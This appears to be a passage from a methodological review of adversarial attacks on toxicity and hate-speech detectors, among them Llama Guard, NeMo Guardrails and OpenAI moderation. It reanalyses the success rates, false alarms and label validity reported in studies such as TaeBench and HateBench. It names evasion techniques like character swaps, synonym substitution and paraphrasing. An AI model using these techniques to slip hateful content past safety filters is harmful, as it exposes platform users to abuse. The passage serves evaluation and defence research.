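| Raw output | 936,742 |
| Remove exact duplicates | 475,248 |
| Remove poor grammar | 425,048 |
| Remove unnatural text | 401,782 |
| Keep only texts that two models judge toxic | 264,672 |

Nearly half of the raw successes were duplicates, so counting successes across many similar attack recipes can greatly overstate how many different texts get past a classifier.

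The last step makes the collection easier for detectors. It removed about 137,000 texts, roughly three quarters of which were still toxic. This share is calculated from the published percentages of toxic texts before and after the step, each based on human judgments of 200 texts. One or both filtering models failed to recognise the toxic texts that were removed, and other detectors may well miss them too.

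To test for false alarms, Zhu and colleagues ran the attacks in reverse, altering benign texts until a surrogate flagged them as toxic. This produced 102,667 raw texts, but only 4,193 passed the filters. The test portions contain 1,575 benign and 38,539 toxic texts from Jigsaw, and 126 benign and 15,989 toxic tweets.

### Four detectors, two kinds of error

Zhu and colleagues ran four detectors on the test portions. The first two are Detoxify, an open-source toxicity classifier, and OpenAI's moderation service. The third, Llama Guard, is a language model that Meta fine-tuned to recognise unsafe content. The fourth, NeMo Guardrails, is a toolkit for building filters around a language model, here GPT-3.5-turbo.

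| Detector | Toxic missed, Jigsaw | Toxic missed, tweets | Benign flagged, Jigsaw | Benign flagged, tweets |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Detoxify | 36.2% | 36.1% | 81.3% | 2.4% |
| OpenAI moderation | 21.7% | 36.4% | 33.4% | 2.4% |
| Llama Guard | 77.2% | 67.4% | 3.5% | 3.2% |
| NeMo Guardrails | 8.9% | 7.3% | 60.3% | 49.6% |

The paper calls all of these numbers attack success rates (ASRs) and describes NeMo Guardrails as the best performer because it missed the fewest toxic texts. But NeMo Guardrails also flagged 60.3% of the manipulated benign texts from Jigsaw. A filter that flagged everything would have an ASR of zero on toxic texts, lower than all four filters tested. Llama Guard flagged only 3.5% of the benign texts but missed 77.2% of the toxic ones.

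Balanced accuracy, calculated here from the table, gives misses and false alarms equal weight. On the Jigsaw texts, OpenAI's service scored highest at 0.72, followed by NeMo Guardrails at 0.65, Llama Guard at 0.60 and Detoxify at 0.41. A site that would rather block too much than too little might still prefer NeMo Guardrails, but it would need more than the ASR on toxic texts to make that choice.

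Every benign text in the test had already fooled a surrogate, so the texts were unusually difficult and the false-alarm rates do not apply to ordinary messages. This selection may also explain why Detoxify flagged 81.3% of the benign Jigsaw texts, if Detoxify and the surrogates were trained on similar comments and made similar mistakes. The tweet figures are also imprecise, because 2.4% of 126 texts is only three.

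The miss rates for toxic texts use all manipulated texts as the denominator, including those whose originals the detector would have missed anyway. Zhu and colleagues also report how often three of the detectors missed the original toxic texts:

| Detector | Jigsaw, original | Jigsaw, manipulated | Tweets, original | Tweets, manipulated |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Detoxify | 9.1% | 36.2% | 17.8% | 36.1% |
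| OpenAI moderation | 24.1% | 21.7% | 24.9% | 36.4% |
| Llama Guard | 43.8% | 77.2% | 26.8% | 67.4% |

Llama Guard missed 43.8% of the toxic Jigsaw texts before any manipulation. If the manipulated texts came from a similar mix of originals, and manipulation never led it to detect a text it had previously missed, the attacks succeeded on about 59% of the texts it had originally detected, rather than 77%.

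However, that assumption is doubtful. OpenAI's service missed slightly fewer manipulated Jigsaw texts than original ones, although the paper describes a general rise in misses. This may be due to how the texts were selected rather than to manipulation making toxicity easier to spot. The attacks started only from texts that a surrogate model had recognised as toxic, and the filters then kept only texts that two more models recognised, so the manipulated set probably contains more obvious cases. Comparing each manipulated text with its own original would separate the effect of the attack from that of the selection.

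These are also transfer attacks, so they do not show how well the detectors would withstand a search aimed at them. *Towards Building a Robust Toxicity Predictor* (2023), which introduced ToxicTrap, reports success rates above 98% against classifiers that can assign several toxicity labels to a text, while the highest rate in the transfer tests was 77.2%. The tests also used old detector versions, the original 7-billion-parameter Llama Guard and OpenAI's text-moderation-007, so the results do not rank the filters available in late 2026.

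### Buying robustness with false alarms

In *adversarial training*, developers add manipulated texts with their correct labels to the training data. Zhu and colleagues did this with Detoxify and DistilBERT (a smaller version of BERT). They retrained Detoxify for the experiment, so its results differ from those above.

| Training data | Detoxify, missed | Detoxify, false alarms | DistilBERT, missed | DistilBERT, false alarms |
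|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Jigsaw only | 54.3% | 1.6% | 75.0% | 56.4% |
| Plus unfiltered toxic texts | 22.9% | 23.8% | 16.6% | 76.3% |
| Plus TaeBench | 23.3% | 23.0% | 14.6% | 75.1% |
| Plus TaeBench and benign texts | 22.8% | 20.6% | 12.7% | 65.5% |
| The same, balanced | 22.9% | 4.0% | 16.3% | 53.0% |

Adding unfiltered manipulated texts cut Detoxify's misses from 54.3% to 22.9%, but its false alarms on manipulated benign texts rose from 1.6% to 23.8%. Its macro F1 on the ordinary Jigsaw test set fell only from 84.0% to 82.6%. Reporting just the ASR on toxic texts and the clean score would therefore make this look like a large gain in robustness with almost no loss in ordinary performance.

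The training data probably explains this. All of the added texts were toxic, so a model could reduce its misses by treating signs of manipulation as signs of toxicity. Adding benign manipulated texts helped only a little, because there were about 1,500 of them and nearly 198,000 toxic ones. After Zhu and colleagues repeated the benign texts until the two groups were balanced, Detoxify's false alarms fell to 4.0%, while its misses stayed at 22.9%.

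For DistilBERT, balancing lowered false alarms from 65.5% to 53.0% but raised misses from 12.7% to 16.3%. The balanced version still made both errors less often than the model trained only on Jigsaw. That model did worse than random guessing on the manipulated texts, probably because two of the three surrogates were DistilBERT models and the attacks kept only texts that fooled a surrogate.

Detoxify's false-alarm rates are based on few texts. According to the paper, they come from the Jigsaw test portion, which has 1,575 benign texts, but two of the five percentages are impossible with that number. All five fit whole numbers of false alarms (2, 30, 29, 26 and 5) out of 126, the size of the tweet portion. The drop from 26 to 5 is unlikely to be due to chance, but the difference between 2 and 5 could be, so these data can't show whether balancing removed all of the increase in false alarms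 or only most of it. DistilBERT's rates fit the larger Jigsaw set, so the two models' false-alarm rates are not comparable.

The experiment also gives little support for the resource-intensive filtering. Detoxify did about equally well with filtered and unfiltered texts, and DistilBERT's miss rate was only two percentage points lower with the filtered ones. Although the paper refers to robustness to unseen attacks, the test texts appear to come from the same 25 recipes as the training texts, so only their wording was new to the models.

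### Average and worst case over several attacks

A classifier has a different ASR for each attack. Chai and colleagues tested BERT without a defence against four attacks, on one collection of tweets about rumours and two collections of hate speech, the second of which consists of posts from a white supremacist forum.

| Attack | What it changes | Rumours | ETHOS | Forum posts |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
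| DeepWordBug | Characters | 56.9% | 65.3% | 65.1% |
| TFAdjusted | Words, using synonyms | 58.3% | 53.6% | 45.1% |
| TREPAT | Phrases, reworded by a language model | 43.6% | 51.4% | 45.7% |
| ExplainDrive | Text at several levels | 75.0% | 68.2% | 70.7% |
| Average | | 58.4% | 59.6% | 56.6% |
| Worst case | | 75.0% | 68.2% | 70.7% |

(The averages are calculations from the published rates.)

On the forum posts, the ASR is 45.1% with TFAdjusted and 70.7% with ExplainDrive, so the reported figure depends on which attack a tester runs. The attacks also rank differently across collections. DeepWordBug is almost as effective as ExplainDrive on ETHOS but 18 points behind it on the rumours.

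Chai and colleagues define accuracy as expected performance over all attacks and generalizability as performance under the most damaging attack. The average suits a platform that faces a mixture of manipulations, but it depends on how common each one is. Weighting four attacks equally is a convenient assumption, since nobody measured their real frequencies. The worst-case measure doesn't depend on frequencies and is appropriate when an attacker can find out which method works best.

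The two measures can rank defences differently. OutReg, another defence in the study, trains BERT to give similar outputs for a clean message and its manipulated version. These are the attack success rates on ETHOS:

| Defence | DeepWordBug | TFAdjusted | TREPAT | ExplainDrive | Average | Worst case |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 65.3% | 53.6% | 51.4% | 68.2% | 59.6% | 68.2% |
| FTML | 42.9% | 31.3% | 50.0% | 65.2% | 47.3% | 65.2% |
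| OutReg | 53.2% | 54.6% | 42.6% | 61.3% | 52.9% | 61.3% |

FTML is the better defence on average, but OutReg is better in the worst case. FTML was designed for synonym attacks, and it lowers TFAdjusted's success rate by 22 points but ExplainDrive's by only 3. Testing FTML on synonym attacks alone would therefore greatly overstate its usefulness against an attacker who can choose another method. On the forum posts, FTML barely helped even against TFAdjusted, lowering its success rate from 45.1% to 44.6%.

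Ordinary adversarial training also helped little on ETHOS. Chai and colleagues added texts manipulated by the first three attacks to BERT's training data, but TREPAT still succeeded 53.9% of the time, slightly more than against the undefended model. This result may differ from TaeBench's largely because ETHOS has only 798 training messages, while Zhu and colleagues had nearly 200,000 manipulated texts.

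Chai and colleagues' own method had the lowest worst-case ASR. A language model writes several new versions of each message, and the system averages the classifier's scores across these versions. With five classifiers instead of one, the worst-case ASR was 26.2% on ETHOS and 31.0% on the forum posts. Both rates are large improvements over undefended BERT, but they cover only four attacks. The definition of generalizability covers every possible attack, and testing more attacks could raise the worst-case ASR but not lower it.

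Taking the worst case from separate attacks also assumes that the attacker uses the same method on every message, but a real person could switch methods when a message is blocked. Suppose one attack gets 30 of the invented classifier's 80 detected messages past it and another gets 44 past it. Hate recall is 0.50 under the first attack and 0.36, the worst case, under the second, for an average of 0.43. An attacker who can try both gains little if they succeed on largely the same messages, but if they succeed on entirely different ones, 74 of the 80 can get through and hate recall falls to 0.06.

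The true figure lies between 0.06 and 0.36, but the separate success rates are not enough to determine it exactly. To find it, the tester has to record which attacks succeeded on each message and count a message as missed if any attack succeeded.

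## Whether a manipulated message is still hateful

A manipulated message that gets past the classifier should count as a miss only if it is still hateful. Testers usually assume it is and copy the original's label to the altered version, so every score under attack depends on that copied label. If the edit removed the hate, the classifier was right to pass the message, but the test records an error. A *valid example* is a manipulated message that human readers still give its original label.

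An attack can easily make a message no longer hateful, because the words it replaces are often the insults. Zhu and colleagues give the example of a comment about "incompetent idiots" running Seattle, which an attack changed to "capable geeks". The classifier did not flag the altered comment, and most readers wouldn't either.

Manipulation can also remove a message's reference to the group it targets. One tweet in *Towards Building a Robust Toxicity Predictor* contains a slur that also has a harmless meaning. Two attacks replaced the slur with synonyms of the harmless meaning, "levee" and "embankment". The resulting tweets are still abusive, but they no longer name the group.

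Misspelling a word doesn't replace it, but Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020) point out in *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* that misspellings preserve the meaning only if readers can correct them. Most people can read "5umm3r", but a message with many worse misspellings may be unreadable. Edits can also make a legitimate message abusive, and a classifier that correctly flags the edited message is then scored as raising a false alarm.

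### Evidence from reviews

Most research on validity uses film and business reviews, which are labelled positive or negative. Morris and colleagues studied two similar attack programs, TextFooler and GeneticAttack. For each attack and collection of reviews, they took 100 altered reviews that had changed the classifier's decision. Ten people per review rated their agreement that the changes preserved the meaning, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The researchers wanted an average of at least 4, but TextFooler averaged 3.28 and GeneticAttack 2.70. The wording of the question matters because people tend to call two texts "similar" if they share most of their words, even when the meanings differ.

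Morris and colleagues then built a stricter version of TextFooler. They used human ratings to raise the minimum similarity for swapped words from 0.5 to 0.9 and to set the minimum for whole passages at 0.98. They also added a grammar checker.

| Collection | Meaning rating, original | Meaning rating, strict | Success rate, original | Success rate, strict |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| IMDB film reviews | 3.41 | 4.06 | 85.0% | 13.9% |
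| Yelp business reviews | 3.05 | 3.94 | 93.2% | 5.3% |
| Single sentences from film reviews | 3.37 | 4.18 | 86.6% | 10.6% |

Success rates fell by 71 to 88 percentage points. This drop does not mean that most of the original successes had the wrong label, since a review can lose part of its meaning and still be negative, and strict limits also rule out some harmless swaps. Removing the grammar checker raised the strict attack's success rates by only about one point.

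TFAdjusted, the strict version, succeeded far more often in the hate speech tests by Chai and colleagues than it did on reviews. Its low success rates on reviews are therefore no reason to think that hate speech classifiers withstand careful word swaps.

Accuracy under attack depends on a message's label rather than its full meaning. In *How do humans perceive adversarial text?*, Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy (2023) asked 378 people to label reviews of up to 50 words as positive or negative. Each participant saw five altered and five unaltered reviews, one at a time, without seeing the originals of the altered ones. Nine word-replacement attacks produced the altered reviews. Participants gave the original label to 71.9% of the altered reviews and 88.8% of the unaltered ones.

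Participants gave the original label to 87.5% of the reviews altered by an attack called IGA, but to only 55.4% of those altered by BAE and CLARE, which is little better than chance. The number of altered words had no measurable effect on how often participants chose the original label, so a tight limit on edits does not guarantee valid examples.

Participants also disagreed with the label of one in nine reviews that nobody had altered, so the attacks are not responsible for the whole 28% of changed labels. If people misjudge altered reviews exactly as often as unaltered ones, the share v that really kept its label follows from

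0.888 × v + 0.112 × (1 − v) = 0.719

which gives v = 0.78. (This is a calculation from the published percentages.) Participants found the altered reviews harder to understand, so they probably misjudged them more often, and the true share may be higher.

Validity also depends on the task. In *Break it, Imitate it, Fix it*, Sinha, Balashankar and colleagues (2023) checked 100 TextFooler examples for a task in which a program decides whether one statement follows from another. Only 51% had the correct label, compared with 86% for the same attack in the review study by Dyrmishi and colleagues. A single word can change the answer in that task, just as a single word in a short hateful message often carries the insult or names the target.

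### Correcting the success rate

If a fraction v of the successful examples still deserve their original label, then

valid success rate = ASR × v

The correction can change which attack looks strongest. In *Contrasting Human- and Machine-Generated Word-Level Adversarial Examples for Text Classification* (Mozes, Bartolo and colleagues, 2021), 43 people altered 170 film reviews by swapping single words. They saw the classifier's response after every change and were told to preserve the meaning. Four attack programs altered the same reviews, and other people then rated the sentiment of the altered reviews.

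| Altered by | Changed the decision | Kept the sentiment | Valid success rate |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| People | 48.8% | 58% | 28% |
| BAE | 43.0% | 82% | 35% |
| GeneticAttack | 38.2% | 86% | 33% |
| SememePSO | 100.0% | 82% | 82% |
| TextFooler | 99.4% | 93% | 92% |

(The last column is a calculation from the other two. Mozes and colleagues left out texts that raters found exactly neutral, so it is approximate.)

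People did better than BAE and GeneticAttack on the raw success rate but worse than both after the correction. They had often changed the classifier's decision by changing the opinion in the review. The experiment is weak evidence of how well a determined person would do, because the participants could only swap single words and tried far fewer versions. Their valid successes took an average of 11 queries, compared with 515 for TextFooler.

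BAE kept the sentiment in 82% of cases in the study by Mozes and colleagues, but participants in the study by Dyrmishi and colleagues gave the original label to only 55% of the texts BAE produced. Mozes and colleagues averaged several ratings per text and used full reviews, in which one changed word is less likely to reverse the overall opinion. Hateful posts are often closer in length to the short texts that Dyrmishi and colleagues used.

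The formula counts every invalid success as a failure, although the attack might have found a valid version if it had kept searching. An attack that keeps searching after an invalid success can therefore have a higher valid success rate.

### Checks on hate speech

Later studies checked directly whether altered messages were still hateful. In *HateBench*, three of the researchers judged 450 altered texts, made by using five attacks against three detectors on each of 30 hateful messages written by language models. They counted a text as equivalently hateful if it was still hateful and still targeted the same group.

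| Attack | Perspective | OpenAI moderation | TweetHate |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| DeepWordBug (characters) | 76.0% | 87.5% | 81.0% |
| TextBugger (characters and words) | 84.6% | 88.5% | 100.0% |
| PWWS (words) | 71.4% | 83.3% | 76.9% |
| TextFooler (words) | 73.3% | 92.6% | 85.7% |
| Paraphrase (whole message) | 34.8% | 44.4% | 39.1% |

Each percentage comes from at most 30 texts, so the differences between the first four attacks may be due to chance. Paraphrasing is clearly worse. Becker and colleagues saw the same problem when they repeated the study. They suspect that the language model's safety training made it tone down the messages it rewrote.

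Most of the other invalid texts had lost the words that name the group. *HateBench* therefore ran TextFooler again and barred it from changing those words.

| Detector | ASR, any word | ASR, group words protected | Valid rate, any word | Valid rate, group words protected |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Perspective | 0.966 | 0.852 | 0.71 | 0.81 |
| OpenAI moderation | 0.974 | 0.955 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| TweetHate | 0.975 | 0.952 | 0.84 | 0.95 |

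(The valid rates are calculations from the published ASRs and shares of equivalently hateful texts. With group words protected, those shares were 95.4%, 96.2% and 100%.)

Protecting the group words lowered the attack's ASR for all three detectors, so it appears weaker, but its valid success rate rose in each case. The rise for OpenAI's service was small and could easily be due to chance.

Becker and colleagues report an attack success rate of 0.711 for DeepWordBug against OpenAI's newer moderation model, and they judged 80% of the successful texts to be as hateful as the originals. This gives a valid success rate of 0.711 × 0.80 = 0.57. But they labelled only ten texts by hand, so the 80% is probably eight out of ten.

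| Texts judged hateful | 95% interval for v | Valid success rate |
|---|---:|---:|
| 8 of 10 | 0.44 to 0.97 | 0.32 to 0.69 |
| 80 of 100 | 0.71 to 0.87 | 0.50 to 0.62 |

(These ranges are calculations using exact binomial intervals, with the ASR held at 0.711. The ASR comes from about 120 messages, so it is itself uncertain by about eight points in either direction.)

Even at the lowest value, about a third of the attacked messages got past the detector and were still hateful. The highest value is more than twice as large, and only more labelled texts can narrow the range.

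"Equivalently hateful" is also stricter than the correction requires. A message that now attacks a different group is still hate speech, and a classifier that passes it still makes an error. Across most of the attacks, Becker and colleagues found that about 80% of the texts kept the same target but more than 90% were still hateful. With v = 0.90, the valid success rate would be 0.64. If the edit removes the target, the message may be only offensive, depending on the definition of hate speech. People still judged 88.5% of TaeBench's raw texts toxic, but that figure can't be used as the share that is still hate speech, because toxic texts may also be only offensive.

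Hate recall requires a wider check than the ASR, because checking only the successful attacks can overstate recall. In the invented test set, the classifier passes 60 of the 100 manipulated hateful messages and flags 40. If 12 of the 60 are no longer hateful, recall on the remaining messages is 40/88, or 0.45 instead of 0.40. But if 8 of the 40 flagged messages are also no longer hateful, those flags are false alarms, and recall is 32/80, which is 0.40 again.

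### What each safeguard misses

Testers can try to prevent invalid examples or filter them out. Restricting the attack to character edits avoids bad synonyms, but it doesn't prevent every change of meaning. In *Towards Building a Robust Toxicity Predictor*, an attack deleted one letter from "weed" and left a message about smoking "wee". DeepWordBug changes only characters, yet in *HateBench*, 12% to 24% of its texts that evaded detection were no longer equivalently hateful.

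A list of words that the attack may not change keeps the targeted group in the message, as the second TextFooler run showed, but the attack can still replace the insult with praise. Protecting the insults too would exclude the misspelled slurs that people write on real platforms, so the test would underestimate how much hate gets past the classifier.

A minimum embedding similarity applies to the whole text, so a message can meet it while losing the one word that made it hateful. In attacks on Perspective, TextFooler's texts averaged 0.87 similarity to the originals and DeepWordBug's averaged 0.79, yet about three quarters of each were still as hateful as the originals. A very high minimum such as 0.98 improves validity but blocks many usable attacks.

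In *A Constraint-Enforcing Reward for Adversarial Attacks on Text Classifiers*, Roth, Jauregi Unanue and colleagues (2024) trained a paraphrasing program to change a classifier's decision while passing two checks. The new text needed a similarity of at least 0.8 to the original, and a separate model estimated whether the two contradicted each other. The program could still soften a sentence by adding "however" or "nonetheless", so the researchers had to ban such phrases separately. In one published success, the program changed a statement that net sales "decreased" to one that they "were limited to" the lower figure. The classifier's label changed from negative to neutral, and some readers might also consider the new sentence neutral.

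Language models can judge far more texts than people can, but their errors affect the estimate of v. Zhu and colleagues used a model that was 76% accurate as a judge, so they combined it with a second classifier. Human raters judged about 6% of the texts that passed both to be non-toxic. GPT-5-mini did better for Becker and colleagues, agreeing with 86.4% of the human labels in the original *HateBench* collection. It labelled 748 non-hateful texts as hateful and 270 hateful ones as non-hateful.

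These published counts imply that GPT-5-mini labels about 18% of non-hateful texts as hateful and misses about 8% of hateful ones. If it made the same errors on altered messages, the measured v would be 0.77 when the true value was 0.80, and 0.55 when the true value was 0.50. A tester can correct for such errors if people also label a sample of the altered messages. Error rates from clean text may be too low, because an edit that misleads the classifier may also mislead the judge. The errors also depend on which group a text is about. GPT-5-mini's F1 score for hate was 0.96 on texts about Christians but 0.75 on texts about Asian people.

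Human raters are the standard for checking all the other methods, but they are expensive, so the samples are small. Raters should label the altered message before they see the original, because someone who has read the original can work out a badly misspelled word that would puzzle a reader on a platform.

### When people disagree about the original

Human raters do not always agree. In *HateBench*, the three raters' agreement on the altered texts was 0.788 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 means complete agreement and 0 means the agreement expected by chance. Morris and colleagues found that on average only about five of their ten raters chose the most common of the five possible answers. Zhu and colleagues required a unanimous vote from three raters and had a fourth person settle disagreements. This gives every text a single label but does not show whether the decision was close.

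Disagreement about how to label the clean messages makes any score harder to interpret. Suppose a second group of raters called 10 of the 100 hateful messages in the invented test set legitimate and agreed with all the other labels. A classifier that matched the second group perfectly would have a hate recall of only 0.90 by the first group's labels. Under attack, some of its apparent misses would be messages that the raters disagreed about before any manipulation. Disputed messages may be overrepresented among successful attacks, because a message that scores just above the threshold needs little alteration to fall below it, and people probably disagree most about these borderline cases.

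The share of altered messages that raters call hateful is therefore hard to interpret without the same figure for the clean versions. If raters call 80% of the altered messages hateful but only 90% of the clean ones, half of the 20-point shortfall existed before the attack. Dyrmishi and colleagues could make this comparison because their participants also labelled unaltered reviews. All 450 texts in the *HateBench* check were altered, so its percentages don't separate the effect of the attacks from ordinary disagreement about what counts as hate.

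Testers can separate the two by showing clean and altered messages in random order to several raters, without telling them which are which. No rater should see both versions of the same message. Publishing each rater's answer, not just the majority label, would let readers recalculate the scores for the messages on which all raters agreed.

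## Comparing robustness claims across classifiers and datasets

*HateBench* provides the clearest evidence of how much attack success rates change from test to test, because Becker and colleagues repeated its attacks on the original messages, a fresh sample from the same collection, and newly generated messages.

### HateBench and its replication

*HateBench* collected 7,838 usable answers about 34 identity groups from six language models and labelled them by hand, 3,641 of them as hateful. The eight detectors it tested on these answers had macro F1 scores from 0.730 to 0.864. It then attacked the two highest-scoring detectors, TweetHate and OpenAI's moderation service, as well as Perspective, which was chosen because so many people use it. The attacks started from 120 hateful messages that all three had detected.

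| Attack | Perspective | OpenAI moderation | TweetHate |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| DeepWordBug (characters) | 0.782 (126) | 0.728 (100) | 0.758 (82) |
| TextBugger (characters and words) | 0.849 (194) | 0.833 (137) | 0.783 (131) |
| PWWS (words) | 0.933 (504) | 0.903 (456) | 0.883 (457) |
| TextFooler (words) | 0.966 (329) | 0.974 (222) | 0.975 (207) |
| Paraphrase (whole message) | 0.824 (19) | 0.939 (11) | 0.833 (17) |

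(Each cell gives the attack success rate, followed by the average number of queries per message.)

Success rates depend far more on the attack than on the detector. Averaged over the five attacks, they differ by at most three percentage points across the three detectors, while TextFooler's success rate is about 20 points higher than DeepWordBug's against each detector. In the human check, fewer than half of the paraphrased texts were still as hateful as the originals, so paraphrasing is less efficient than it looks.

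All three detectors had caught these 120 messages, so the success rates don't count the hateful messages each detector misses without an attack. Across the whole collection, OpenAI's service caught 90% of the hateful messages and TweetHate caught 81%.

When Becker and colleagues attacked the same 120 messages again, the rates for Perspective and TweetHate changed by about one point on average. PWWS and TextFooler gave exactly the same rates as before. The largest change was 0.050, for paraphrasing against TweetHate.

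Next, they drew 120 other messages at random from the same collection. Success rates fell by an average of 0.062 across two detectors and six attacks (the five above and the TextFooler run that does not change group words). In the paper's text, the two detectors are TweetHate and OpenAI's model, but the 0.062 matches only the published rates for TweetHate and Perspective. For instance, TextFooler's success rate against Perspective fell from 0.966 to 0.883.

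The order of the twelve figures hardly changed, with a rank correlation of 0.92 (1 means the rankings are identical, and about 0 means they are unrelated). On the newly generated messages, the rates differed from the original rates by an average of 0.047 for Perspective and 0.038 for TweetHate; some were higher and some lower. The finding that TextFooler gets more messages past these detectors than DeepWordBug does is therefore reliable, but a rate of 0.85 can't be assumed accurate to the second decimal.

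### Six messages below the threshold

Becker and colleagues found a flaw in the original sample that might explain the fall. When selecting messages, *HateBench* counted anything that OpenAI's model scored above 0.055 as detected, but it used a threshold of 0.37 during the attacks. A message with a score of 0.2 would have entered the sample as detected hate and then counted as non-hateful before anyone had edited it. Six of the 120 messages scored between the two thresholds.

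Becker and colleagues argue that a shift of this size can be explained if 5% of the messages are borderline, but the arithmetic doesn't support this. If an attack succeeds on 80% of the other 114 messages and all six borderline ones count as automatic successes, the success rate is (6 + 0.80 × 114) / 120 = 0.81, only one percentage point higher than without the borderline messages.

The six messages probably did not count as successes. Four of the five published rates for OpenAI's model correspond to whole numbers of messages out of 114, but not out of 120 (0.728 is 83/114, for example), which suggests that the attack program skipped the six. The mismatch also affected only OpenAI's threshold, while the 0.062 is an average for Perspective and TweetHate, whose thresholds did not change.

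The original sample also had too few messages from jailbroken models, meaning models given a special prompt that bypasses their safety rules. These messages made up 83% of the sample but 95% of the set from which the researchers said they had sampled at random. Chance would almost never produce such a gap in 120 messages, so the sample may have been unusual in other ways too.

Ordinary sampling error could account for much of the fall. Becker and colleagues report a p-value of 0.0012, but their test treats the twelve differences as independent, although all twelve come from the same two sets of 120 messages. If the fresh sample happened to contain messages that are harder to disguise, most of the rates would fall together. Calculated from the published rates, the standard error of the average difference is about 0.014 if the attacks succeed on unrelated messages and about 0.047 if they all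 succeed on the same ones. The fall of 0.062 is therefore between 1.3 and 4.5 standard errors, so it could be anything from unremarkable to almost certainly real.

### Is OpenAI's newer model more robust?

By the time of the replication, OpenAI had retired the model that *HateBench* attacked, so Becker and colleagues ran the attacks on its successor, using the same 120 messages.

| Attack | Older model | Newer model | Change |
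|---|---:|---:|---:|
| DeepWordBug | 0.728 | 0.711 | −0.017 |
| TextBugger | 0.833 | 0.772 | −0.061 |
| PWWS | 0.903 | 0.860 | −0.043 |
| TextFooler | 0.974 | 0.991 | +0.017 |
| TextFooler, group words protected | 0.955 | 0.825 | −0.130 |
| Paraphrase | 0.939 | 0.920 | −0.019 |

They describe this as an improvement of 0.05. That number averages the sizes of the changes and ignores their direction, so it counts TextFooler's higher success rate against the newer model as an improvement. When direction is included, success rates fell by 0.042 on average, and half of that comes from the run with protected group words. Across the other five attacks, the average fall was only 0.025.

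A success rate of 0.86 measured on 120 messages has a standard error of about 3.2 percentage points. The difference between two such rates from separate samples has a standard error of about 4.5 points, so a gap of up to nine points could be due to chance. If the two models had been tested on different messages, an improvement of four or five points would have been indistinguishable from no improvement.

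Because both models faced the same messages, a paired analysis is possible. It counts only the messages on which the attack succeeded against one model and failed against the other. If the models are equally robust, the attack should succeed against each on about half of these messages.

TextBugger got about 95 of 114 messages past the older model and 88 past the newer one. Those totals fit very different splits:

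| | Past the older model only | Past the newer model only | p-value |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Greatest possible overlap | 7 | 0 | 0.02 |
| Smallest possible overlap | 26 | 19 | 0.37 |

(These are calculations from the published rates, assuming that both tests used the same 114 messages. The p-value is the probability of a split at least this uneven between two equally robust models.)

There is fair evidence that the newer model is better if the overlap is as large as possible, but practically none if it is as small as possible. The published rates don't show which case is closer to the truth, but a file with the result for each message would.

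The run with protected group words gives a clearer result. Its rates correspond to about 109 successes against the older model and 94 against the newer one, and even the least favourable split, 20 against 5, has a p-value of 0.004. Part of the change may come from differences in how the two teams ran the attack, because the attack's success rate against TweetHate also changed by 0.035 between the two studies. Still, the newer model probably resists this attack better. The attack is important because its texts nearly always still name the targeted group.

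Detecting a five-point improvement across all attacks would require a larger test. If the two models' results differ on 15% of messages, a paired test needs about 470 messages for an 80% chance of detecting the improvement. With a separate sample for each model, the tester would need about 750 messages per model.

### Model or training data?

Comparing different models is also difficult because they often come with different training data. Gröndahl and colleagues ran into this problem in 2018, when they tested six automatic attacks on seven combinations of model and dataset. All of these classifiers are now obsolete, but the table of results is still one of the few that show the same network trained on different datasets. It gives the F1 score of the hateful class.

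| Model and data | Clean | Letters swapped | Digits for letters | Spaces added | Spaces removed | Common words added | Harmless words added |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Logistic regression on characters, Wikipedia | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.75 | 0.54 | 0.48 | 0.47 |
| Neural network on characters, Wikipedia | 0.75 | 0.55 | 0.59 | 0.75 | 0.56 | 0.50 | 0.48 |
| Zhang network, Davidson's tweets | 0.43 | 0.31 | 0.00 | 0.04 | 0.00 | 0.04 | 0.01 |
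| Zhang network, Waseem and Hovy's tweets | 0.76 | 0.27 | 0.09 | 0.43 | 0.00 | 0.64 | 0.50 |
| Zhang network, tweets on refugees and Muslims | 0.69 | 0.23 | 0.03 | 0.08 | 0.00 | 0.18 | 0.14 |
| LSTM, Waseem and Hovy's tweets | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.19 | 0.42 | 0.00 | 0.27 | 0.15 |
| Logistic regression on words, Davidson's tweets | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.04 | 0.18 | 0.01 | 0.48 | 0.45 |

("Harmless words" are frequent words from the non-hateful part of the training data.)

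Adding common English words lowers the Zhang network's score by 0.12 when it is trained on Waseem and Hovy's tweets, and by 0.51 when it is trained on the tweets about refugees and Muslims. The architecture is the same in both cases, so reporting either number alone as the robustness of "the Zhang network" would be misleading. The second dataset has only about 2,400 tweets, compared with nearly 16,000 in the first, which may be why the network learned a more fragile rule from it.

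The experiment does not isolate the effect of training data, though. Gröndahl and colleagues attacked each version on test messages from its own collection, so the attacked messages also differed between versions. Attacking both versions on the same messages would create a different problem, because the version trained on Waseem and Hovy's tweets would fail on the tweets about refugees and Muslims even without an attack. Its clean score was 0.83 on its own test set but only 0.44 on those tweets.

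The two models trained on Waseem and Hovy's tweets can be compared more directly, since the training data and the attacked messages are the same. Gröndahl and colleagues write that the Zhang network resisted all attacks better than the LSTM did, but in their table the LSTM has the higher score when letters are swapped (0.40 against 0.27) and when digits replace letters (0.19 against 0.09). The Zhang network is clearly better only when the attack adds words.

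Gröndahl and colleagues also conclude that character-based models withstand attacks better than word-based models. The reason is clear when spaces are removed, because a word-based model then treats the whole message as one unknown word. The evidence on the other attacks is weaker, because the researchers attacked the character-based models only on Wikipedia comments. These comments have a median length of 42 words, about twice that of the tweets, so a few changes leave more clues intact in each message.

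### Classifiers trained on the test's own attacks

Training a classifier on the attack it will face can greatly improve its score. Gröndahl and colleagues tested the Zhang network on Waseem and Hovy's tweets with digits substituted for letters. Adversarial training raised its score from 0.09 to 0.77, slightly above its score on clean tweets. Their program always replaces a given letter with the same digit, so the network could learn the new spellings. When the program swapped random letters instead, adversarial training raised the score from 0.27 to 0.67.

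Mou and Lee built this kind of training into their later detector, which combines a language model's representation of the text with a recurrent network. They used the same six methods to produce extra training messages and to create the test attacks, with 1,000 hateful messages for each attack. The extra training messages came from the training set and the attacks from the test set, so the detector had trained on the methods but not on the messages used in the attacks.

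A version of the detector trained with only three of the six methods is the closest the paper comes to a test on unseen attacks.

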